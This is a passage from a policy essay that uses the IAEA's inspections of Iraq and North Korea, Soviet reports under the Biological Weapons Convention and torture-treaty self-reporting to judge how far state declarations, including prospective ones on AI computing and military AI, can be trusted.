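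If a reader takes the clean report as a sign of general restraint and halves the odds, 3 to 7 becomes 1.5 to 7, and the reader's estimate falls to 18%. An analyst who had no declaration but searched for unexplained loads and found none would reach the same estimate. The reader has therefore taken as much reassurance from a report that excludes the military as the analyst would from an actual search for military activity.

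Across 100 such states, the reader would expect about 18 programmes when there are 30. The error also lowers the reader's later estimates. Suppose a declaration has given an unexplained load a likelihood ratio of 6. If such a load then appears, the reader's estimate rises to 56% when it should rise to 72%. A government that required, say, a 60% chance of a programme before confronting another state would fail to act, although the correct estimate is above its threshold.

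A clean civilian report could provide some reassurance if states with hidden programmes were less likely to file one. A secret project might take engineers and chips from civilian laboratories and leave gaps in their records. Suppose 80% of states with a programme file clean reports, compared with 90% of states without one. If the chance of a hidden programme was initially 30%, a clean report lowers it to about 28%. A clean report would halve the odds only if states with a programme were half as likely to file one as states without, which is implausible if their armed forces keep separate staff and facilities.

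Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has learned from Grossman's apples to treat silence as an admission might double the odds after seeing a blank military line, raising the probability to 46%. Under a lawful exemption, doubling the odds is as unjustified as halving them. This mistake could lead a government to speed up its own military programme in response to a line that every party had left blank.

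### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Experiments can test whether people respond to a report as the calculations show a rational reader should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory of unravelling with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed.

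Unravelling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more leniency withheld more.

In a simple version of such a game, the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. A receiver who thinks silence is uninformative will guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by staying silent, so the average number behind a silence is 1.5. The receiver's guess is twice as high as it should be, and senders have no reason to change until receivers learn to guess lower.

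The experiment gives some support to the worry about false assurance, but it tested a different mistake. Its receivers should have been suspicious of silence, but they were too generous about it. With a civilian AI report, the reader's mistake is to treat a good report on one subject as evidence about another, and silence allowed by an exemption may not mean there is anything to hide. People who neglect missing information in the experiment's simpler setting might well neglect it in AI reports too, but the experiment did not test that.

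Laboratory games usually rely on students who play for small sums. Intelligence analysts specialise in what other governments hide, can consult colleagues and classified sources, and may be blamed more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, so they are less likely than students to overlook a blank military line. But students can be told the right answer after every round, while an analyst may wait decades to learn whether a state had a secret programme, and may never find out. If repeated feedback is what makes people sceptical, expertise may not fully replace it.

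Ministers are probably at greater risk of false reassurance than their analysts, because they often read only a short summary and may not know what the underlying form left out. A minister who negotiated the agreement also has a political reason to present a clean report as a success. The summary could reduce the risk of false reassurance by listing the exempt activities next to the findings.

Members of the public are closer to the students in expertise, but they have less reason to concentrate because they aren't paid for correct estimates. Many will see only a headline that a country has passed its AI review. The laboratory result is most relevant to them, although the effect may be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. Public opinion matters because legislators may relax export controls or cut spending on verification if voters believe the danger is over.

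## Iraq and North Korea: nuclear declarations with hidden programmes

Iraq and North Korea both declared nuclear material to the IAEA but left out some of their nuclear work. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for nearly two decades without finding its weapon programme, but in North Korea they found evidence contradicting the declaration within three months of receiving it. Both states had the same kind of agreement with the IAEA, so comparing them helps explain when a false or partial declaration helps inspectors discover what was left out.

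### How inspectors checked a declaration

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. As Carlson points out in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), this gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that these states have no undeclared material.

Most of the work is accounting. The state lists its material and then reports every change. Inspectors compare those reports with each plant's own books, count and weigh items, and measure samples. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. From time to time the plant takes stock, and the agency calculates a balance:

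material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 5 kg and ships 3 kg should hold 42 kg. If inspectors find 41.9 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.1 kg. If they find 34 kg, the missing 8 kg is about what the agency considers enough for a nuclear weapon.

All four terms in the calculation describe declared material. If the state secretly buys uranium and enriches it in an undeclared plant, none of them changes, and the declared store still balances. The method is good at testing whether a declaration is correct but poor at testing whether it is complete.

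Before 1991 the IAEA rarely looked beyond declared sites. Michael Wilson, who represented Australia on the agency's Board of Governors from 1988 to 1993, explains why in its essay collection *Personal Reflections*. Safeguards agreements allowed a "special inspection" if a state's information was inadequate, but the agency had never used this power to look for undeclared material. Its inspectors could not search where they liked. Other governments would have seen a demand for access as a political act, and the agency would have needed the Board's support and possibly the Security Council's. It also had no intelligence service to tell it where to look.

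### Iraq's balanced books

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1972. Its declared work centred on Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad with reactors supplied by the Soviet Union and France. Israel bombed the largest reactor in 1981, before it had started up. The fuel that remained at the site included highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, and inspectors regularly checked that it was still there.

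The secret programme began later, according to Wilson, and Iraq never added the programme's equipment and materials to its declared inventory. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then given up. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors did not visit. Because the plant did not run on declared material, the accounts for that material still balanced.

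On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced the result of another inspection. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told an MP that the inspectors had concluded that "all material under safeguards could be accounted for". A week later another MP asked whether the government would seek a report on how reliable that inspection was. Hogg replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990).

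The inspectors' finding was accurate, but it covered only the material that Iraq had placed under safeguards. Iraq later disclosed that soon after the invasion it had begun a crash programme to take enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel. The IAEA judged that, if Iraq had solved the technical problems, this could have given it enough material for a bomb sooner than its own enrichment plants would have. In November the inspectors could confirm that the fuel was present, but they could not learn from accounting that Iraq planned to remove it.

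The hidden programme came to light because Iraq lost the war. According to a chronology by the IAEA (1991), Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered inspections of the sites Iraq declared and any others a new UN Special Commission chose. Iraq's answers were grudging and incomplete. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site. In September, Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents on the weapon programme.

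On 18 July the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told the Board that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by enriching uranium in secret. Later that year the British delegate told an IAEA meeting that Iraq had pursued a military nuclear programme "over a considerable period of time".

### Whether the reports misled governments

Hogg's second answer is good evidence for critics who fear false assurance. When an MP asked how far the government could trust an inspection, Hogg cited the inspectors' reputation to end the discussion. Britain was by then preparing to fight Iraq, so he had no reason to protect a friendly government. But he may have wanted only to support the agency in public, whatever British intelligence believed. The exchange also does not show that the inspection changed British policy.

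Iraq's acceptance of safeguards had been politically useful before, although it had not reassured Israel. In 1982, when the IAEA's members debated Israel's air raid, Iraq and its supporters argued that Israel had undermined the safeguards system by attacking a country that accepted it.

Other governments had reasons largely unrelated to the IAEA's reports for overlooking Iraq's activities. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Wilson recalls that several permanent members of the Security Council and major nuclear exporters openly preferred Iraq. IAEA inspectors later found documents in Iraq showing that several states with advanced nuclear industries had allowed exports of relevant materials and technology. Some of the goods also had ordinary industrial uses. Wilson attributes the exports to carelessness and short-term commercial interest, not to an intention to help Iraq build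 a bomb. He doubts the Board would have supported a special inspection in the 1980s even if the agency had asked for one.

Wilson sat on the Board for part of that time and had an interest in spreading the blame, but the export documents support him. He also notes that national intelligence agencies failed to detect the programme, although they had far greater resources than the IAEA and did not depend on its reports.

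Governments that discover a violation may keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken an international rule by showing how many states break it and by making the violator look more threatening to its neighbours. Governments that enforce the rule therefore publicise violations selectively. This could explain silence about Iraq only if governments knew what it was doing, but Wilson's account suggests they did not know the full extent. Trade and the war with Iran are more likely explanations.

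The reports probably made Iraq easier to ignore, but they were not the main reason governments ignored it. Even without inspections at Tuwaitha, exporters would have wanted Iraq's business and its backers would have wanted it to hold off Iran. The reports probably had more effect on legislators and the public. As in the earlier probability example, a clean report on the declared part of the programme was almost no evidence about the rest.

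### New rules after Iraq

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors strengthened the safeguards system, mostly by using powers the agency already had. It reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared sites. It asked states to report more of their nuclear imports and exports and to provide the designs of new plants earlier. It also allowed the agency to use information from national intelligence services. Some governments worried that this would make the agency dependent on Washington, and the Board refused to pay for extra staff to collect and assess intelligence. Exporting countries agreed to sell nuclear goods to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

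The Board made a larger change in 1997 when it approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that a state can sign alongside its first. A state that signs it must declare nuclear material and also things such as uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual declared plants, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

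The longer declaration makes cheating harder. A state with a secret enrichment plant previously had to leave out only the plant and its uranium. Under the protocol, it must also hide the factory that made the enrichment machines and the laboratory that developed them, and inspectors or an intelligence agency might discover any of these omissions. The protocol's main weakness is that states can choose not to sign it.

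### North Korea's declaration of May 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only on 10 April 1992, almost five years late. On 4 May it submitted its first declaration, the Initial Report. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, says the report contained some surprises. The agency had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. North Korea now listed a larger reactor it had built itself, two much bigger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

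The US government already knew much of this. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that US intelligence discovered the home-built reactor in the early or mid-1980s, and that the press described a suspected reprocessing plant in 1989. The declaration was valuable mainly because it let inspectors into the plant to ask about its past operation and take samples, which satellites could not do.

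North Korea said that it had run the plant only once, in 1990, to process a few damaged fuel rods from its own reactor, and that this had yielded about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon. It also admitted separating a few grams in the 1970s from the research reactor's fuel.

This account was unusually easy to test because it was specific. It stated which fuel had gone into the plant, how long the fuel had been in the reactor, when the campaign took place and how much plutonium came out. These details had to agree with each other and with whatever remained in the plant.

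### Why the plutonium and the waste should have matched

A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. This plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 at first, but the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of the plutonium-239 turns into heavier forms, or isotopes, such as plutonium-240 and plutonium-241. The mix of isotopes therefore depends on the fuel's history.

Workers extract the plutonium by dissolving the fuel in acid and chemically separating the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. Traces of plutonium always stay behind in the waste. Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical processes, so those traces should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium product. As a hypothetical example, if plutonium-240 makes up 2% of the product but 4% of the traces in the waste, the product and the traces cannot have come from the same batch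 of fuel.

The samples from North Korea showed this kind of mismatch. Albright reports that the share of plutonium-240 in the waste, and in the sealed cabinets where technicians handled the plutonium, differed from its share in the product that North Korea had presented. In a briefing to members of the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match. He said there should be two more gloves somewhere, plutonium that matched the waste and waste that matched the plutonium.

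Another test estimated when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the plutonium was last purified. About 5% of the plutonium-241 will have decayed after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. Wipes from inside the cabinets suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than only in 1990.

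The agency also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium in total. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first apparent inconsistencies to July 1992.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s had become mixed with newer waste, and that the agency had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few of the differences, but it could not explain others, particularly the measurements from the cabinets.

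The samples could show that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, but not how much more. A South Korean press report of March 1993 put the agency's estimate at no less than 148 grams over the three campaigns. 148 grams is less than 2% of the 8 kg needed for a weapon. Albright, who also drew on intelligence, thought that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not settle whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

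These figures differed because it was unclear which fuel North Korea had processed. The extra plutonium would amount to at most a few tens of grams if it came from the research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Leon Sigal writes in 38 North's *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling* that US nuclear laboratories later estimated the total at between 90 grams, the amount North Korea had declared, and less than a bomb's worth.

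Demetrius Perricos, a senior IAEA inspector, recalls that the North Koreans allowed wipe samples because they did not know what the samples could reveal (*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory). The agency had only recently gained access to the technique, partly through its work in Iraq. A government that hides something similar today will know the risk and can clean its equipment, refuse samples or keep the secret work out of declared buildings.

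### The satellite images and the demand for access

The mismatch implied undeclared waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium would be no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Enough plutonium for one weapon would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres, while the 90 grams North Korea had declared would leave only about 18.

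In September 1992 the agency accepted a North Korean offer to let its officials visit undeclared sites. They visited two at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, and concluded that one was unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building under military control.

The United States then supplied satellite images showing that the building once had two storeys. North Korea had piled earth around the lower one, making it look like a basement. Earlier images also showed trenches, perhaps for pipes, between the building and the reprocessing plant. The inspectors had been inside the building without suspecting that there was a lower floor, so access to the site was of little use until someone could tell them what to look for.

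The images also showed an outdoor site that North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. IAEA inspectors could recognise it partly because its layout resembled the waste store for the Soviet-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which they had already inspected and knew well by then.

North Korea's declaration did serve as a baseline for other evidence. The samples suggested that waste was missing from the declaration, and the images suggested where it might be. Either would have been easier to dismiss alone, because a landscaped field could have been innocent and a strange isotope ratio could have been a mistake. When North Korea objected to the use of foreign intelligence, the IAEA replied that it could not ignore information about the two sites, because the inconsistencies in its samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

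North Korea also said the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose. The agency answered that it had no interest in military activities as such, but that calling a site military was not grounds for keeping inspectors out if they had reason to think it was relevant. It offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

Talks failed to resolve the matter, and on 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, the first sought at an undeclared site. Later that month the Board met in closed session and looked at the satellite pictures in sequence, from the original structures to the disguised ones. Wilson, who was there, says the pictures were decisive. Twenty-two of the Board's 35 members sponsored a resolution supporting Blix, and the Board adopted it without a vote on 25 February.

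On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, citing its refusal to give the agency access to information and sites. The Board did not need proof that North Korea had hidden enough plutonium for a bomb, and nobody had such proof. Refusing access is the kind of procedural violation that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI.

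The violation was well documented, but the response was weak. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. China also opposed sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it emptied its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. A deal with Washington that October froze the plutonium programme but postponed inspection of the two sites for at least five years.

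That inspection never happened, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that the agency has never been able to verify the Initial Report. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Sigal blames much of the breakdown on American policy. He points out that North Korea agreed to safeguards when the United States and South Korea suspended their annual Team Spirit military exercise, and announced its withdrawal days after the exercise resumed. In his view, North Korea was willing to accept verification in return for better relations. That may explain why it stopped cooperating, but not why the waste and plutonium did not match, since North Korea had processed the fuel before the dispute began.

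### Why the declaration exposed one programme and not the other

The table compares the two cases.

| | Iraq before 1991 | North Korea in 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it have to declare the hidden work? | Yes | Yes |
| What was wrong with the declaration? | It left out the enrichment programme | It understated the plutonium and apparently left out two waste sites |
| Did the hidden work use a declared plant? | Mostly not | Yes, the reprocessing plant |
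| What could inspectors check? | Whether declared material was still there | Whether the product, the waste and the plant's history agreed |
| Did inspectors have outside intelligence? | None that the agency made known | Satellite images from the United States |
| When did the agency find the problem? | After Iraq's defeat in 1991 | From July 1992 |

The most important difference is that North Korea's undeclared plutonium had passed through a plant that it declared. Once inspectors could take samples there, the equipment and waste gave them evidence that the operators could not easily change. Iraq enriched uranium at Tarmiya, a site it had not declared, so every line of its declaration could be correct without mentioning the site.

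The two cases also differed in other ways. By 1992 the agency had better laboratory techniques, permission to use national intelligence and a Board that did not want to fail again. Powerful governments had found Iraq useful during its war with Iran, whereas North Korea had few allies. An inspector with the methods and political backing of 1992 might have found more in Iraq, especially at Tuwaitha, where some of the secret work took place close to declared buildings. Two cases are too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

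The Iraqi and North Korean cases support the narrow conclusion that a declaration is most useful when it is detailed and the hidden activity shares facilities or materials with the declared one. The isotope ratios contradicted North Korea's declaration because it specified one reprocessing campaign, with particular fuel, in a particular year. If North Korea had reported only that it owned a reprocessing plant, the ratios would have been consistent with its declaration.

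In Baker and colleagues' terms, North Korea hid an undeclared use of a declared site, while Iraq hid undeclared sites. The same distinction applies to computing capacity. A secret training run in a listed data centre might leave a mismatch between the centre's records and its use of chips and electricity, but a run in a secret data centre would leave no mismatch at the listed one. Digital records are also easier to alter than the isotopes in a tank of waste, so inspectors could not assume that traces of a secret run would survive.

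### Getting intelligence to the inspectors

If a hidden programme is separate from the declared one, inspectors depend on somebody else to tell them where to look. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines why governments often withhold such information. A government may want to expose another state's violation but fear that the evidence will reveal how it was obtained. A satellite photograph shows how much detail the satellite can capture, and a report from inside a laboratory may identify the person who wrote it. An international agency can reduce the problem if it can analyse the evidence and act on it without revealing the source.

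Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell.

The second finding calls for some caution because the IAEA improved its handling of intelligence while exporters were tightening their controls and inspectors were gaining new powers, and the effects are difficult to separate. Any count of undeclared facilities also omits those nobody has found. The finding about sharing is easier to accept because it concerns a more direct effect and fits the North Korean case, in which the Board saw the American images behind closed doors.

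Secrecy also creates problems for the agency. Governments that supply intelligence can influence whom it investigates by choosing which suspicions to pass on, and the agency is harder to hold to account when it cannot show its evidence. North Korea exploited these problems. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records North Korea's demand that the agency apologise for acting on "false information from the third country". The agency could answer the charge because its own samples had raised doubts before the American images arrived. Its position would have been weaker if it had relied on those images alone.

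Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks for both intelligence services and inspectors in sharing intelligence, but concludes that sharing is critical to effective verification. The same problem would arise with AI. A government that detected an undeclared data centre through an informant or a hacked network might prefer to say nothing, and an AI inspectorate that could not keep secrets would receive few tips.

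### Both states had to declare everything

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade both Iraq and North Korea to make nuclear weapons, and their safeguards agreements covered all their nuclear material. The standard agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military purpose, such as fuelling a submarine, if it first makes arrangements with the IAEA. Neither state's hidden work fell under that provision. The two cases therefore show how declarations perform when a state conceals a banned programme, but they provide no direct evidence about declarations that lawfully leave out military work.

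If military sites had been exempt from inspection, North Korea's statement that the two sites were military would have been a legal defence, and Blix would have had no right to demand entry. The agency would still have found the mismatch, because its samples came from a declared plant. But North Korea could have replied, as a state with a lawful weapon programme might, that some of the plant's output had gone to its armed forces, and the agency could not have called that a violation.

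## Soviet biological weapons and the annual treaty reports

Inspectors caught North Korea because they could take samples in a plant it had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, has no inspectors. Instead, its parties have sent each other annual reports since 1987. Almost forty years of reporting can therefore be used to test the argument that modest reporting duties make disclosure a habit, which may in time extend to the armed forces. The Soviet Union is the hardest case for that argument, because it filed a report every year while it ran the world's largest biological weapons programme.

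### What the parties report

At a conference in 1986, the parties agreed to submit annual reports to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports originally had four parts, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's tiny secretariat. States listed laboratories that met very high safety standards or specialised in permitted work related to the convention, reported unusual outbreaks of disease, and described how they encouraged scientists to publish and to meet foreign colleagues. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April.

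In 1991 the parties added forms for national biodefence programmes, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past offensive or defensive programmes. They also added a box for states with nothing to declare. They have since dropped the form on scientific contacts, leaving six forms.

The convention allows defensive research, such as work on vaccines and detectors, and military laboratories are not exempt from the reports. Offensive work is banned everywhere, so a state with a secret weapons programme is hiding a violation, as in Iraq and North Korea, rather than using a military exemption. The duty to report is weaker than in those cases, however, because it comes from conference decisions and is not legally binding. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), an automatic transcript, records the head of the support unit reminding delegates that the reports are "neither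 declarations nor a substitute for verification".

### Five Soviet reports

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines and also developed weapons. The armed forces ran their own laboratories.

American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US House of Representatives, a double agent then told the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992 do not show whether it affected policy. If Soviet leaders believed the agent, they had reason to disbelieve a true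 American statement, and no annual report could have changed their minds unless they could check it.

The Soviet Union was one of 17 states that took part in the first exchange in 1987. None of its five reports up to 1991 disclosed an offensive programme. The original forms made this omission easy because they covered permitted work and had no section on defence programmes or past weapons work. Soviet officials could leave out a laboratory or describe its work as peaceful, and nobody had the right to visit and check.

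The form for reporting disease outbreaks was more promising, because an accident at a secret laboratory can make people outside it ill. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people downwind of a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. The annual reports could not be used to check this explanation, because they began in 1987 and covered only the previous year. Even if they had begun earlier, the Soviet government, which lied to its own doctors, could have given the same false explanation on the form.

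People who had worked in the programme revealed it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments raised his account privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the team saw equipment that was hard to explain otherwise, including chambers for testing airborne germs. The denials continued, and that September the Soviet Union contributed to a conference paper on compliance, according to an index of documents in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

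### What Russia admitted in 1992

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, banned biological weapons work in April 1992. Russian journalists learned more from the ban than they had from five years of annual reports, and *Izvestiya*, a leading Moscow newspaper, ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived".

The new form on past programmes was due for the first time that spring. Russia used it to acknowledge an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, but Russia said little about Biopreparat's role or how much material the programme had produced. In the mid-1990s the US government called the report incomplete and in places misleading, and complained that Russia's next reports added nothing new.

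The annual reporting form had some value because it gave the new Russian government an official occasion to admit what its predecessor had hidden, and gave Washington and London a signed account to compare with what the defectors had told them. But the admission came after the defection, the visits and the collapse of the Soviet state. The habit of annual reporting is a poor explanation for it, since the previous five reports had not become more candid.

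In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to non-military sites, with military sites to follow. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Russian officials said they had invited American and British representatives to tour one facility immediately, but the visitors wanted time to prepare. A US official rejected the idea of a reciprocal gesture because Russia was the one that had to deal with "the legacy of a 20-year Soviet violation". Some visits to civilian sites took place, but none to military sites ever did.

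The military documents on the Soviet programme remain classified, and the officers who ran it have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from scientists and administrators in Biopreparat, the programme's civilian part.

In its 2024 compliance report, the State Department assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme and was violating the convention. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Russian government maintains that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work. The public evidence cannot settle the matter, and neither can Russia's annual reports, because Russia would probably file them whether or not it had a programme.

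### How many states report

The table shows how many states reported in each year.

| Years | Reports received in each year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2022–2025 | between 92 and 100, then 106, 113, and 108 by 12 September 2025 |

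The totals up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives the next two exact figures. It also describes a steady rise since 2017 that passed 100 only in 2023, so the 2022 figure should lie between the 2021 total and 100. The incomplete count for 2025 is from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The record of 113 reports represents about 60 per cent of the convention's 189 parties. Participation first reached half of the parties in 2021.

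Fewer states reported in 2003 than in 1991, which suggests that reporting did not become a habit by itself. Much of the later growth followed practical help. Before 2006 the UN had no explicit authority to remind a state that its report was late. That year the parties created the support unit, told it to send reminders three months before the deadline, and asked each government to name an official contact. The rise had begun in 2004, so the reminders cannot explain all of it.

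Training has probably also helped. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit ran 55 training events for officials from 145 parties. The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Many of those 35 are small states that probably have little to declare and few people to fill in the forms, so their silence may have the kind of innocent explanation that Dye described.

By August 2025, 63 parties, a third of the total, had reported in each of the last six years. From 1987 to 2021, only nine states reported every year: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia (counting the Soviet reports). China missed only the first two years, and North Korea reported once. A government can report every year and still run a secret weapons programme, so a perfect record shows little more than that it reports on time.

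### Who reads the reports

Governments decide whether to make their reports public. They made 35 to 40 per cent of them public between 2017 and 2021, and the share was 35 per cent in August 2025. More states report than before, but the share open to the public has not grown.

Other governments can read all the reports, though few officials do. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who prepare the reports. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent rarely or never did. The participants were not a representative sample, but their job was to know the system, so interest elsewhere in their governments may well be lower. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the reports. For many years it could not offer translations either, and a printed set ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages.

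No published study appears to have audited the reports against independent evidence. The closest, *BWC confidence building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes low participation, concerns about whether the reports are complete and accurate, little analysis, and restricted access to many of the reports. These concerns are not enough to calculate an error rate. The one large test of accuracy is the Soviet case, in which the reports failed completely on the most important question.

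The lack of readers weakens both the argument from habit and the argument that reports give intelligence agencies a baseline. An agency could check a list of laboratories against satellite images or a defector's account, and some may do so in secret. But states are likely to write reports carelessly if they expect nobody to read them. In the same poll, 77 per cent of the officials saw value in discussing the reports together, which the parties do not yet do.

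### Whether the habit reached military laboratories

The annual treaty reports disclose some military work. The public American and British reports cover the military biodefence centres at Fort Detrick and Porton Down, including what each centre is for, who funds it and roughly what it works on. No current scheme offers as much information on military AI. These reports show that a state can disclose a military laboratory's work in outline without publishing its secrets.

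The form's wording leaves some doubt about what other states include. One proposal made between 2018 and 2020 was to clarify that the section on biodefence covers military as well as civilian programmes, so some governments probably did not already read it that way. The parties have not changed the forms since 2011, and have made no major change since 1991.

Even a state that reports conscientiously may omit its most sensitive work. In September 2001 American journalists revealed secret US biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government regarded the work as defensive and legal. It had filed a treaty report every year and had pressed others to be open, but it had left these projects out of its reports.

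Attempts to go beyond reports have also failed. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. A new working group, whose subjects include transparency and verification, began in 2023. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the parties could not agree on a programme of work in December 2025, and their planned three-day meeting closed on the first day. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the parties made more progress on a draft the following August, but that Russia and Iran raised objections, and any party can block agreement.

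Russia wants the reports to cover more military work. It has proposed a new form for military biomedical activity in other countries, and repeated the proposal in August 2026. Russia has long accused the United States of running suspicious laboratories in countries neighbouring Russia, so the new form would mainly increase disclosure by the United States. Years of reporting have evidently not removed the suspicion that the reports were meant to reduce.

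Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The biological reporting system has stayed weak, partly for a practical reason. CBW Events notes that simpler forms would be easier to fill in but less informative, while more detailed ones might reduce the number of reports. Negotiators have worked mainly on raising participation, which they can count, and participation has risen.

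### Why reporting on torture may change behaviour

Research on human rights treaties is more hopeful about self-reporting. Parties to the UN Convention against Torture report periodically to a committee of independent experts. The committee questions government representatives in public and publishes recommendations, which the next report should address. Charities and lawyers can submit their own accounts, known as shadow reports, so the committee does not have to rely on the government's version.

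In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) tested whether this process influenced how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. They compiled original data on the reports that states had sent to the committee, analysed their statistical relationship with abuse, and concluded that the process did influence its extent. They also looked for evidence of how it might do so domestically, through campaign groups, news coverage and legislatures.

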